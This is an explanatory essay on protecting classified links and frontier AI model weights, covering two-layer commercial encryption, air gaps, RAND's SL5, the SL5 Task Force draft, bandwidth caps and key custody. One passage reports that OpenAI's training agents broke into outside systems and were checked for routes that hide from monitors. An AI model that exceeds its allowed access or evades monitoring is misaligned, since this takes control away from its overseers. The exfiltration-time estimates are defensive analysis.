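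New versions of the supporting annexes have the same date as the package. The new certificate annex revises the rules on staff roles and on choosing certificate authority products, and adds quantum-resistant algorithms as an objective. The administrative changes seem to reflect a concern that two strong tunnels offer limited protection if an attacker can take over the computers that control them.

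### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose that an attacker could get through each layer 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the layers fail independently, the probability that both are open at once is

*p*² = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. That is about 53 minutes a year.

Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for shared causes. They call the fraction of one component's failures that also strike the other β. If β is 10%, a shared failure has probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each layer also fails on its own with probability 0.009, and both do so together with probability 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is

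β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081,

or about 1 in 925. The shared failures make up more than nine-tenths of that.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Chance that both layers are open | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 53 minutes |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1.7 hours |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 9.5 hours |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 44 hours |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 88 hours |

With β at 10%, adding a third layer that is open to the same shared failures would reduce the chance of all layers failing together only from 1 in 925 to 1 in 999. Keeping two layers and halving β to 5% would reduce it to about 1 in 1,700. An organisation should therefore look for what its two layers have in common before it buys a third.

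The same figures allow a rough comparison of CSfC with Type 1. If β is 10%, a single certified encryptor is safer than two commercial layers only if it is open less than 1/925 of the time. Two fairly ordinary products can therefore compete with one very good one if they share few weaknesses. The 1% figure is only illustrative, and the true figures for listed products may be much better or worse.

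The two layers can fail together in several ways. Their manufacturers may use the same open-source encryption library or the same processor. If that processor's random-number generator is faulty, both encryptors could produce keys that an attacker can guess. One engineer may configure both layers and make the same mistake twice, or one administrator may hold passwords for both despite the rules.

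The layers also share algorithms. Dunker and Green say that both must use encryption from the NSA's approved suite, so a practical attack on AES could defeat both. The NSA evidently considers such an attack much less likely than a software error, and the history of AES supports that judgement. The Rule of Two mainly protects against bad implementation and management.

Software experiments give some reason to expect that developers working separately will make some of the same errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of an anti-missile program written independently from one specification, then ran each on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases significantly more often than chance would predict, and some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Two companies that implement the same IPsec standard may also make mistakes in the same difficult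 parts, though we can't estimate from student programs written in the 1980s how often this happens in modern encryptors.

An intelligent attacker can also worsen the odds by waiting. The table's odds hold only if an attack needs both layers to be open at the same moment, but an intruder who takes over the outer encryptor in March can stay there until a flaw appears in the inner one in September. Quick detection in the gray zone limits how long an intruder can wait, so the case for two layers depends on monitoring.

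### Adoption and cost

Agencies have had an approved multi-site design since 2012, and the NSA was still revising it in 2026, which indicates continuing demand. Dunker and Green also quote an internal policy that makes a CSfC solution "the first option considered" when an NSA organisation must meet a security requirement. This shows that the agency is willing to trust CSfC with its own information, although it may still choose another option.

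Some sellers market CSfC as a direct substitute for certified encryptors. Iron Bow's *Commercial Solutions for Classified* (2023), a brochure from an approved integrator, lists "TACLANE replacement" among the uses of the multi-site package. TACLANE is General Dynamics' line of HAIPE encryptors. The brochure suggests that Iron Bow expects customers to want this replacement, but it doesn't show how many agencies have made it.

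Public evidence on cost is also thin. Curtiss-Wright's *NSA two layer encryption slashes cost and development time* (2023) is about products for stored data, which the company sells. The saving on equipment and development is plausible because manufacturers can spread their costs over many commercial customers. But an agency has to weigh that saving against the cost of a second encryptor at every site, two management systems, constant monitoring, and replacements when products leave the list. A small organisation could easily spend more on staff than on equipment.

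Type 1 equipment still has advantages in several situations. An agency joining an established HAIPE network can't use two commercial tunnels instead, because its encryptors must work with those at the other end. HAIPE also supports multicast. Where an enemy might capture the equipment, a certified device with tamper protection is safer. NSA's *CSfC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* lists anti-tamper and TEMPEST protection as further requirements that may come up, and an ordinary commercial encryptor may not meet them.

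Organizations can use CSfC together with high-assurance government equipment. The NSA's 2026 package for stored data includes guidance on doing so, and the agency describes its general policy as using the right tool for the job.

### Products from a market that attackers know well

Critics point out that CSfC draws its encryptors from the same commercial market as the VPN appliances that attackers regularly exploit. These appliances are attractive targets because they face the internet and control access to everything behind them. Attackers can also buy one, take it apart and practise on it for months, which the custody rules for Type 1 devices make much harder. Common Criteria testing checks that a product meets published requirements, but a product can pass with a flaw that nobody has thought to look for.

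The programme is designed with the expectation that individual products will fail. The NSA lists product diversity, tested components and periodic reassessment among its safeguards, and the classified data remains encrypted if the outer appliance is compromised. Using popular commercial products also has some benefits, because many researchers examine them and manufacturers can release urgent fixes without waiting for NSA recertification.

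This protects well against an attacker with one flaw in one product. It is weaker against a major intelligence service, which may hold unpublished flaws in many manufacturers' products and pick whichever pair it needs. Even that attacker has to break into the outer encryptor, cross the gray zone unnoticed and break into a different device from there, and could be detected at each step. Two commercial layers are clearly better than one. Whether they match a good Type 1 device depends mostly on β.

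### Measuring independence

Researchers could estimate part of β from public records. For each pair of products that agencies use together, they would check whether the serious flaws found in one product over several years, or the libraries containing those flaws, were also present in the other. If they examined 30 flaws and found none shared, they could be about 95% confident that the shared fraction was below 10%. Showing with the same confidence that it was below 1% would take about 300 flaws with none shared. Manufacturers could help by publishing lists of the software components and chips in each product.

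Published flaws would still leave out the errors people make when installing and running the equipment. Measuring those would require the NSA to release summaries from its registrations and reassessments, showing how often it found the same misconfiguration in both layers or one person in control of both. The most direct test would be to give skilled attackers control of the outer encryptor on working systems and record how often they reached the red network, how long they took, and whether anyone watching the gray zone noticed.

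## The case for no outside connection at all

Advocates of full isolation point out that an encryptor is itself a computer on a hostile network. Its black port has to accept whatever arrives, and its software must read each packet's outer header and find the right key before it can check the authentication tag. An attacker can keep sending malformed packets in search of a mistake in that code. Using two commercial layers makes the attack harder, but the outer layer is exposed in the same way. Without an outside connection, there is no encryptor exposed to packets from outside.

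An encryptor may also fail without its owner discovering the flaw for years. When isolation fails, an inspector can often find a physical cause, such as an extra cable or a forgotten modem.

Isolation also hinders an intruder who has already got in. On a connected network, an intruder can look around, send back what they find and issue new commands. Malicious software that reaches an isolated network on a disc has to follow instructions its makers wrote in advance, perhaps without ever seeing the network.

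The intruder then needs a way to get the data out, which is difficult with something as large as a frontier model's weights. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, the intruder could copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes, but a hidden channel that leaks through a wall or a power line is usually far slower. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a proposal from the AI safety institute MIRI, calculates that copying a much smaller model, with 70 billion parameters, at 5 kilobits per second would take over three years. The same channel could carry a 256-bit key in a twentieth of a second, so its low speed protects weights much better than it protects keys or passwords.

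### RAND and Security Level 5

In AI security, this view is most closely associated with the report *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Its highest level, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged it "not currently feasible to defend an internet-connected system" against such a state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, based on an interview with two of the report's authors, the necessary measures could take five years to put in place.

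SL5 allows two ways of storing weights. One is on a "completely isolated network", where RAND expected training to happen, as well as any research that needs direct access to the weights. Several people must approve anything that leaves the network, including paper documents, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month by all routes combined. Any device that carries data out must have a storage capacity of no more than 1% of the size of the weights.

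The other is a sealed device that would run the model without releasing its weights, much as existing hardware modules use an encryption key without revealing it. RAND expected companies to serve customers from such devices, which did not yet exist. It therefore exempted models in production from its recommendation of complete isolation, because the public can't use a fully isolated model.

At 50 gigabytes a month, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 20 months. But RAND warns that a thief might not need all of it, because a compressed copy can work nearly as well and part of a model may be enough. It advises laboratories to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size. On that assumption, a thief could take a useful copy in two months, so the limit works only if reviewers also notice what is leaving.

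RAND's recommendations are based largely on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the highest security levels. Some thought that SL3, two levels below the top, was enough against any attacker. Others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, the report's first author, proposed a White House-led effort to reach SL5 in two to three years. He wanted air-gapped access for the most flexible kinds of work on sensitive material, and narrower software interfaces and output limits elsewhere. The government would first build small pilot facilities to run trained models, then full-scale SL5 data centres that it would own and operate with private partners. He wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states.

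Others have since supported the idea. In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) present air-gapped AI as a strategic necessity. They start from concerns about data security and privacy when organisations use cloud-based models. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) also builds on an air-gapped network.

In 2024, RAND said that SL5 was not yet achievable. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that organisations can now use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running trained models. The design depends on limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Training is harder to secure this way because researchers keep changing the software.

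### What isolation requires

An isolated network needs its own cables and switches. Dividing one switch into two networks in software isn't enough, because a single configuration error can join them.

It also needs its own administrators' computers and login servers. If staff manage it from their office laptops, anyone who takes over a laptop has a way in. Many programs are also designed to contact an outside server for updates, licences or the correct time, so the operator has to provide a local substitute for each one. Taking the time from GPS, as data centres often do, can also be a problem because it requires a radio receiver.

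Management ports are easy to overlook. Most servers contain a small second computer with its own network connection that lets an administrator restart the machine or reinstall its software, even when the machine is switched off. Cooling and power equipment may have a similar connection for the manufacturer's technicians. An operator who cuts the main network but leaves one of these connections in place still has a path to the outside.

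RAND recommends that operators remove cameras, speakers, Wi-Fi modules and antennas from machines that hold weights, and remove or glue shut their USB ports. At SL5 they must disable these parts physically, since an intruder could reverse a software setting. Staff would also inspect every device frequently, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, hidden devices and replaced cables. The room needs protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented intelligence, to limit electrical and acoustic leaks.

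Operators can test an air gap by running a program inside the network that constantly tries to reach an internet server. Many operators of classified networks do this. One expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. RAND doesn't say how many networks this covered or how serious the events were, but the figure suggests that even experienced operators have to keep checking their air gaps.

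### Real and claimed air gaps

The master signing key for the internet's domain name system, which translates website names into addresses, is one of the clearest public examples of strict isolation. The operators keep copies of the key in hardware modules inside safes at two American sites. About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers connect a module to a laptop that has no hard disk or network connection, sign the data for the coming months and lock the module away again. They carry the files in and out on USB sticks and publish video of the procedure. Strict isolation is practical here because the system handles only a few small files each quarter.

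Commercial products are harder to judge. TelecomTalk's *Airtel's Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity* describes a Google system that the Indian telecoms company Airtel installs for defence and government customers. Airtel says the system runs without any connection to the internet or Google's cloud, and that Airtel's own teams manage it on site. If so, the system meets the loose definition of an air gap, but whether it meets the strict one depends on what the customer connects to it.

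OpenAI's training environment is offline in a narrower sense. In October 2026 the company said it had removed live internet access from frontier training after its AI agents broke into outside systems. The models now use an "offline world" of saved web pages, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026). OpenAI wanted to stop its models from reaching outside systems, whereas RAND was mainly concerned with spies, but a remaining outside connection is a problem for both aims.

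OpenAI had earlier cut back its connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that its test agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services", which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI also said that the agents found no route they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, and that it had since applied patches and tighter network restrictions. The episode supports the advocates' claim that every remaining connection adds software that can be attacked. It also suggests that OpenAI blocks the internet with software and network rules rather than an air gap.

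### Moving data across the gap

The simplest way to move data across an air gap is to carry it on a disc or drive. This is slow, and the computer that reads the disc or drive still runs software that a malicious file could exploit. An advocate of air gaps would reply that people check each of the limited number of files that pass through a transfer desk, while an encryptor may process millions of packets a second from anyone who can reach it.

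A data diode is faster. It has a light source on the sending side, a fibre, and a light detector on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source, so no software fault can make the fibre carry data backwards. Most internet protocols require replies, so a computer on the sending side has to supply them in place of the real recipient. The receiver can't request lost data again, so the sender adds redundant data. It might send 12 blocks for every 10 blocks of content, encoded so that the receiver can rebuild the content from any 10.

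An inward diode can bring in updates and training data, along with any malware hidden in them, but stolen weights can't leave through it. An outward diode can send monitoring records to a separate network where an intruder can't alter them, a use that RAND suggests at SL4. A thief could also try to send weights through an outward diode, so it needs a speed limit. A site with one diode in each direction has a two-way path again, and its security depends on the checks at each end.

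A device called a guard makes those checks and passes only data that meets set rules. *The Doc Ock Problem*, by Owl Cyber Defense, which makes this equipment, describes checking that data has the expected format and values at every entry and exit. OPSWAT sells a system that scans each file for malware and removes risky content before sending the file through a diode. Guards work best on simple data, such as a temperature reading that must be a number within a certain range. They can't reliably tell whether a complex program is harmful, so people also have to review software.

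RAND wants several people involved in these decisions. From SL4 up, changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours so others can object. At SL5, nobody may work on the system alone.

### One software update

Suppose the manufacturer of a cluster's AI chips releases an urgent fix for the software that runs them. An employee downloads it to an ordinary internet-connected computer and checks the manufacturer's digital signature. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the file since the manufacturer signed it, but an intruder at the manufacturer could have altered it before then. Engineers therefore scan the file and run it for a day on spare servers, watching for unexpected behaviour.

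On Wednesday two reviewers approve the update. A colleague writes it to a new write-once disc and prints the update's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. A courier takes the disc to the isolated site, and the printed hash travels separately. Two employees there load the disc on a standalone computer and check that the update's hash matches the printed one. They install the update on a few servers first, then on the rest, and compare the installed software with an approved reference copy. They keep the disc at the site until they destroy it. An inward diode would save the courier's journey, but the checks would take just as long.

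If the servers start crashing, the manufacturer will want to see the error logs. A connected site could send them in minutes. At the isolated site, staff first have to remove anything sensitive and get several approvals, and the logs count towards the monthly 50-gigabyte limit. Under SL5, nobody may connect the manufacturer's diagnostic equipment, even if the whole cluster is down.

### Costs and replies

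This process makes it harder to keep software up to date. SL5 includes the requirements of the lower levels, and one suggestion at SL3 is to install critical updates on production systems within seven days. The update in this example would meet that target, but a laboratory might have dozens to process at once. RAND also doubts that popular machine-learning software would pass a strict review, because it depends on so many other packages. Advocates can reply that an unpatched flaw matters less if few attackers can reach it. That is true of flaws exploited over a network, but isolation doesn't help much against an insider or a malicious file that gets through the checks.

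The main drawback for researchers is losing remote access. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that separating AI data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the security benefit would justify the burden on a company that did this alone, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). The same article cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who said that thousands of researchers build, change and test the company's training environments.

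RAND's answer is to give most researchers a restricted interface and let only a few work freely with the weights. At SL3, for example, it limits direct access on an isolated network to 50 people. Some of its experts thought limiting access to a few dozen people was essential, while others called it unnecessary or unworkable. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports OpenAI's statement that live internet access isn't necessary for training or most evaluation. This offers some support for working offline, but it concerns what the models need, and Adler was talking about the people who train them.

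An isolated site also needs more staff and equipment, including spare servers for testing, its own support systems, and at least two people for every task that involves the weights. RAND suggests a security team of about 100 at SL4 and above. Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, but this includes buildings and other infrastructure that a laboratory might need anyway. He gave no separate figure for isolation.

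Nevo accepts that a company investing heavily in security on its own would fall behind its competitors, which is partly why he wants the government to lead. He also says his plan would provide "optionality", since the country would develop the tools and facilities now and decide later whether a particular model was dangerous or valuable enough to need them. This would avoid slowing every AI project immediately, though someone would still have to pay for the preparation.

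*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues) also leaves the choice open. It says that protecting research ideas from highly capable states could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work and travel, and that each organisation must weigh the burden of these measures against the value of the idea. MIRI suggests saving money by tolerating slow leaks. This would reduce spending on shielding, but researchers would still have to travel to the site.

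## A proposed mix for AI laboratories: an isolated network joined by encryptors

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would require a laboratory to cut its most sensitive network off from the internet but would let it join its own sites with encrypted links. The laboratory would keep the model weights in smaller networks, which it could not join to one another with such links.

The mix responds to the complaint that full isolation would force researchers to live beside the data centre. In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) said that getting all the frontier engineers to move to the desert would be "extremely hard to pull off". She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft and is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues,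 2026) describes a small core team working with about 100 technical contributors, including security engineers from frontier laboratories. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of choosing to.

The Task Force published version 0.1 in March 2026 and posted it as a preprint in May. A web copy, hosted at a private address rather than on the Task Force's own site, is marked "updated June 4, 2026" but still has the version number 0.1 and no list of changes. The June update seems to have left the design unchanged, since its rules on encryptors, enclaves and outbound bandwidth match the March text and the only evident addition is a tool for leaving feedback on each control.

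The draft has 43 controls, written as additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, so a missing requirement may simply have been postponed. The draft assumes an attacker with a state's resources and up to $1 billion to spend on an operation.

### Two tiers

The wider tier, called the SL5 Network, has no external connections but can include data centres and offices in different cities. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* gives San Francisco as an example of an office location. Researchers could work far from the data centre but not from home, because every computer on the network must be in a "Red Zone", a space built to the government's rules for compartmented intelligence, with no wireless devices or cameras.

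The inner tier consists of Weight Enclaves. These hold the models the laboratory has chosen to protect at this level, along with every system that touches their weights, including those for training, running and fine-tuning them. Each enclave occupies a single facility. A laboratory can build several but may not network them directly. Only tested and digitally signed code runs inside, and engineers can't write and run code there interactively.

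Suppose a researcher in San Francisco has an idea for a faster way to train models. The researcher first tries it on a small model in the wider network, where code can run in a confined environment before anyone has fully reviewed it. To try it on the frontier model, the researcher sends the code through the encrypted link to the data centre, where colleagues test and sign it before it enters the enclave and runs. The frontier model's weights never leave the enclave, but a summary of the results passes out through its boundary, which limits the flow of outgoing data, and returns to the researcher over the encrypted link.

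The staffing rules may reduce this convenience somewhat. Only people with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Since every terminal is in a Red Zone, a laboratory would have to give most of its researchers that clearance or find many escorts. A later version will probably have to relax the escort rule for thousands of people to use the network.

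Training data and outside software still have to enter the network. They first go to a physically separate staging area, where automated tools screen them and people review what the tools flag. The Task Force concedes that no current screening method is good enough against sophisticated attackers, who might hide a few harmful examples in a vast set of training data.

The draft covers only development and internal use, so a company would need another design to sell access to a protected model. RAND's 2026 plan for data centres that only run trained models is one candidate. It relies on data diodes and on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified, which are more practical when the software stays fixed.

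### The links between sites

All traffic between facilities must pass through at least two inline network encryptors in series, made by different suppliers. The SL5 Task Force's *Cryptographic Protection* control also requires each encryptor to use a cryptographic module validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3.

The pairing follows the NSA's Rule of Two but is stricter, because the draft doesn't allow two products from one company. However, the control doesn't require a monitored gray zone between the encryptors, so an intruder who took over the outer one might go unnoticed. Later versions could fill this gap, because the Task Force plans to build on the Pentagon's requirements for cloud systems that hold Secret data.

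FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that hold its keys and do the encryption. It has four levels. A Level 3 module has to identify each operator individually and erase its unprotected keys if someone opens its cover. The certificate differs from NSA Type 1 certification in several ways:

| | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 | NSA Type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The cryptographic module | The whole device |
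| Who judges it | A private laboratory tests it; a US–Canadian government programme issues the certificate | The NSA |
| What outsiders can read | The certificate and a description of the module | Very little |
| Who can buy the product | Usually any company | The government, its contractors and sponsored organisations |

The narrower coverage matters because a manufacturer may leave the code that reads incoming packets, and the web page or command line that administrators use, outside the validated module. Two Level 3 certificates therefore give little assurance about the code that an attacker on the line would probably target first.

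The draft describes Type 1 as a higher standard that may be preferable "if government cooperation is available". It leaves open whether Level 3 is enough. A laboratory with federal sponsorship could try a Type 1 encryptor in series with a commercial one, since the two would probably have less in common than two commercial products. The laboratory would then have to follow the government's custody rules.

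The draft also requires traffic from the enclaves to travel in a protected distribution system, which is cabling inside hardened or alarmed conduit, when it leaves a Red Zone. Government facilities for compartmented intelligence need this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires it for encrypted enclave traffic too. This is practical between two buildings on one campus. Read literally, the rule would also cover a summary of results sent from an enclave to San Francisco, but nobody could guard a conduit for hundreds of miles. The architecture overview recommends protected cabling for "nearby connections", so the rule is probably intended only for connections within a campus.

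Anything too large for an enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive that a courier carries to another site. If the journey takes a day, moving 2 terabytes this way averages 185 megabits per second. The laboratory then depends on its couriers, its locks and the secrecy of the drive's key. The rule most restricts a laboratory that wants to train one model across several sites, because the sites need to exchange updates often.

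### Whether "air-gapped" still fits

The Task Force applies the term to both tiers. In the strict sense, it fits neither.

The SL5 Task Force's *Isolation of System Components* control calls Weight Enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks". It also allows code to enter them and other systems to send requests to the models inside. Those exchanges need some connection, and an intruder elsewhere in the SL5 Network could try to attack through it.

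The wider network resembles SIPRNet in that the link between San Francisco and the data centre may cross a telephone company's lines. The control on encryption between sites doesn't cover who should own those lines.

It would be clearer to call the wider SL5 Network cryptographically separated and its enclaves bandwidth-limited than to call the network "air-gapped". A company's board that approves an "air-gapped" network may assume that outsiders can't reach it, and so spend too little on the encryptors that they can reach. Defenders of the term can point out that people already use it for SIPRNet, and that the SL5 Network would still be a large improvement on an ordinary corporate network.

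### The bandwidth cap

The most distinctive control is a limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. The SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration* control requires hardware to enforce this limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices a theft. A transmitter with its clock fixed at a low speed could do this. An intruder who controlled every computer in the enclave could then send data out at that speed but no faster.

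The time needed to steal a model is

*t* = 8*Nb* / *r*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model), *b* is the number of bytes used to store each one, and *r* is the cap in bits per second. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 megabit per second it needs 16 million seconds to leave, which is about 185 days. A thief who first compresses each parameter to half a byte has to move only 0.5 terabytes, which takes about 46 days.

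The Task Force hasn't set a figure for the cap. The 1-megabit example is looser than the limit RAND proposed in 2024, which was 50 gigabytes a month (about 0.15 megabits per second). The last row of this table follows RAND's advice to assume a thief needs only a tenth of the model.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 megabit per second | At 50 gigabytes per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 2 TB | 185 days | 40 months |
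| Compressed to half a byte per parameter | 0.5 TB | 46 days | 10 months |
| A tenth of the full size | 0.2 TB | 19 days | 4 months |

These times assume that the thief can use the whole line and steals from a single enclave. Legitimate traffic would slow the theft, but a thief inside four enclaves that hold the same model could take a different quarter from each and have the compressed copy in under 12 days. A laboratory therefore has to set its limit for all its enclaves combined.

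A tight cap also restricts the laboratory's own work. Models write text in tokens, which average roughly four characters in English, so 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second. If each AI agent produces 50 tokens per second, about 600 agents would use all of that capacity. A laboratory that wants thousands of agents doing research would have to send out less data per agent. The SL5 Task Force suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and combining results before they leave. A protected model could also write only a high-level plan for less capable models in the wider network to carry out.

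Another suggestion is to move data-hungry systems into the enclave. This saves bandwidth but puts more software next to the weights.

The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, as the Task Force acknowledges. If developers learn to build equally capable models at a tenth of the size, stealing one will take a tenth of the time. The cap does almost nothing to protect research ideas. Thiergart said that a valuable algorithmic secret may be "just a couple lines of code", and a 10-kilobyte file would take less than a tenth of a second to send out.

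### Can encryptors be trusted between enclaves?

The largest network question in the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* is whether several validated encryptors in series can secure a long-distance link against attack by a state. *Open Questions* raises this about links between enclaves, which the draft currently forbids, but it matters just as much for the wider network, where the draft already relies on two encryptors.

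The different treatment makes sense if the main aim is to protect weights. A training link might run at 100 gigabits per second, fast enough to copy out a 2-terabyte model in under three minutes. An attacker who broke both encryptors on the San Francisco link would get only the data allowed out of the enclave under the cap, plus the research code and ideas already in the wider network. For a laboratory that values its ideas as highly as its weights, the San Francisco link is also a serious risk.

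Supporters of government-certified encryptors could call the ban excessive, since the United States already sends Secret traffic across untrusted lines. Advocates of full isolation could object that even the office link goes too far. The Task Force invites evidence on the question and says it may change the requirements. Other designers have probably faced the same dispute. Comer and Young (2026), in *Applying STPA*, a presentation on securing an AI data centre against states, mention resolving a "long-wire" debate by considering what users needed.

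An expert attack on a working pair of encryptors, like the test suggested for CSfC systems, would provide some of that evidence. If the attackers got through, that would be a good reason to keep the ban and reconsider the office links. A failed attack would be weaker evidence, because a state may know of flaws the testers don't.

### Reception

No frontier laboratory appears to have publicly adopted or rejected the design. Engineers from several laboratories contributed to it, which suggests interest but doesn't commit their employers. OpenAI's decision to train without live internet access follows one part of the approach. Detailed public criticism of the encryptor and enclave rules is hard to find, so the draft has had little public scrutiny from outside the project.

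Laboratories may well start with the easier controls in RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026). It lists 262 of them, meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, and RAND expects a laboratory to be able to introduce them within six to 12 months. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3. But a laboratory that finishes SL3 before it plans for SL5 may build new data centres with the wrong walls, cabling and chips for SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, without a change of course, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI has begun to automate AI research.

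Government standards are moving in a similar direction but are less demanding so far. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from July, examines threats and gaps and offers "basic recommendations". According to the law firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training, which leaves a gap for new standards to fill.

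A laboratory could try the Task Force's design on a small scale before building anything new. It could put an older model in a single enclave, set a cap and have researchers use the model for a few months. The trial would show how often they reached the cap and how long they waited for someone to approve their code.

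## Can the keys be kept secret?

With a sound encryptor in place, an eavesdropper has to guess or steal the key. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so stealing it is far easier. The key is only 32 bytes, short enough to fit on a scrap of paper, and a thief can copy it without removing the original. Encryption therefore means guarding a small secret and watching the people who handle it, instead of guarding thousands of miles of cable.

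### The life of a key

Suppose two bases on a Secret network share a pre-placed key for the month of March. The NSA generates the key at a central site, where a dishonest employee or a hacker in the site's computers could copy it. If the random numbers used to make the key are predictable, by accident or by design, an attacker can calculate the key without stealing a copy.

The key then has to reach both bases. For much of the Cold War, it travelled on paper or punched tape. A courier carried it in a sealed package, and a custodian at each base locked it in a safe. The courier or a custodian could copy the key, though the courier would have to break the seal. An electronic system can send the key in encrypted form to a computer in the custodian's office, so the people who run the network in between never see the unencrypted key.

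The custodian moves the key to a handheld loader, and a technician plugs the loader into the encryptor. Anyone who borrows an unlocked loader may be able to put the same key into another device. Once the key is in use, the encryptor's tamper sensors protect it from a thief who tries to open the case, but not from malicious software that already controls the encryptor.

Replacing the key gives a thief another opportunity. Both encryptors have to switch keys at the same time, so the custodians need April's key before March ends. A thief who copies it early can read April's messages as the bases send them. Finally, staff erase March's key from the encryptor, the loader and the office computer, or burn the paper copy in front of a witness. If they sign the record but keep a copy of the key, that copy will still decrypt any March traffic that an opponent recorded.

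### Shared keys, pairwise keys and certificates

The damage from one theft depends on how the network assigns its keys. For 1,000 encryptors, the main choices compare as follows:

| | One shared key | A key for each pair | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret keys in the network | 1 | 499,500 | 1,000, plus the authority's signing key |
| Secret keys in each encryptor | 1 | 999 | 1 |
| What the keys from one stolen encryptor give a thief | Every site's traffic | That site's traffic | The ability to pose as that site |
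| Work to add another encryptor | Load one key | Create 1,000 keys | Sign one certificate |

Pairwise keys limit the damage from a stolen encryptor, which exposes only 999 of the 499,500 possible links, or 0.2%. But changing the keys monthly means producing and delivering about six million a year.

A shared key is easy to deliver but hard to revoke. If one of 1,000 devices is lost, the operator normally has to send a new key separately to each of the other 999. *Key Management for Multicast* (1999), by Wallner, Harder and Agee of the NSA, describes a quicker method. The operator arranges the devices as the leaves of a tree and gives each device the keys for every branch between it and the trunk. To exclude a lost device, the operator replaces only the keys on its path. In a tree that splits in two at each of ten levels, this means sending 19 encrypted keys. Whoever has the lost device can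 still read any recorded traffic that was encrypted with the old key.

With certificates, each encryptor can generate its own private key and never release it. Only the public key goes to the certificate authority for signing, so couriers don't carry any secret keys that could be copied. The authority becomes the main target, because a thief with its signing key can issue certificates to fake devices. For the government's classified systems, CNSS assigns the root authority, which certifies all the others, to the NSA. Agencies can run their own authorities beneath it.

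### The Walker case

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold keys to the Soviet Union for more than 17 years. According to ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022), he walked into the Soviet embassy in 1967, in debt from a failed restaurant, and offered cryptographic material. After he retired from the Navy in 1976, he depended on others for access, most importantly Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman. Whitworth was charged with selling communications and cryptographic material through Walker between 1975 and 1984, according to Judge Boochever's ruling on his appeal. The trial court found him guilty on twelve counts.

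Walker's keys were especially useful because the Soviets also knew how the machines worked. In January 1968 North Korea captured the American spy ship USS *Pueblo*, which was carrying a KW-7, the code machine that US forces used most widely. The U.S. Naval Institute dates Walker's first deliveries of key lists to the same month. The armed services knew that they had lost the machine, but they didn't know that Walker was supplying the keys, so they assumed that the Soviets couldn't read its traffic.

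According to the naval history blog Station HYPO, the NSA modified the KW-7 after the capture and kept it in service, expecting daily key changes to protect it. Walker sold the manual that described the modifications. Whitworth photographed manuals for the KW-7 and KWR-37 machines, along with code lists and publications for five more systems. The Soviets also gave Walker a device to place on top of a cipher machine. It recorded the settings of the rotors, the wired wheels that scrambled each letter.

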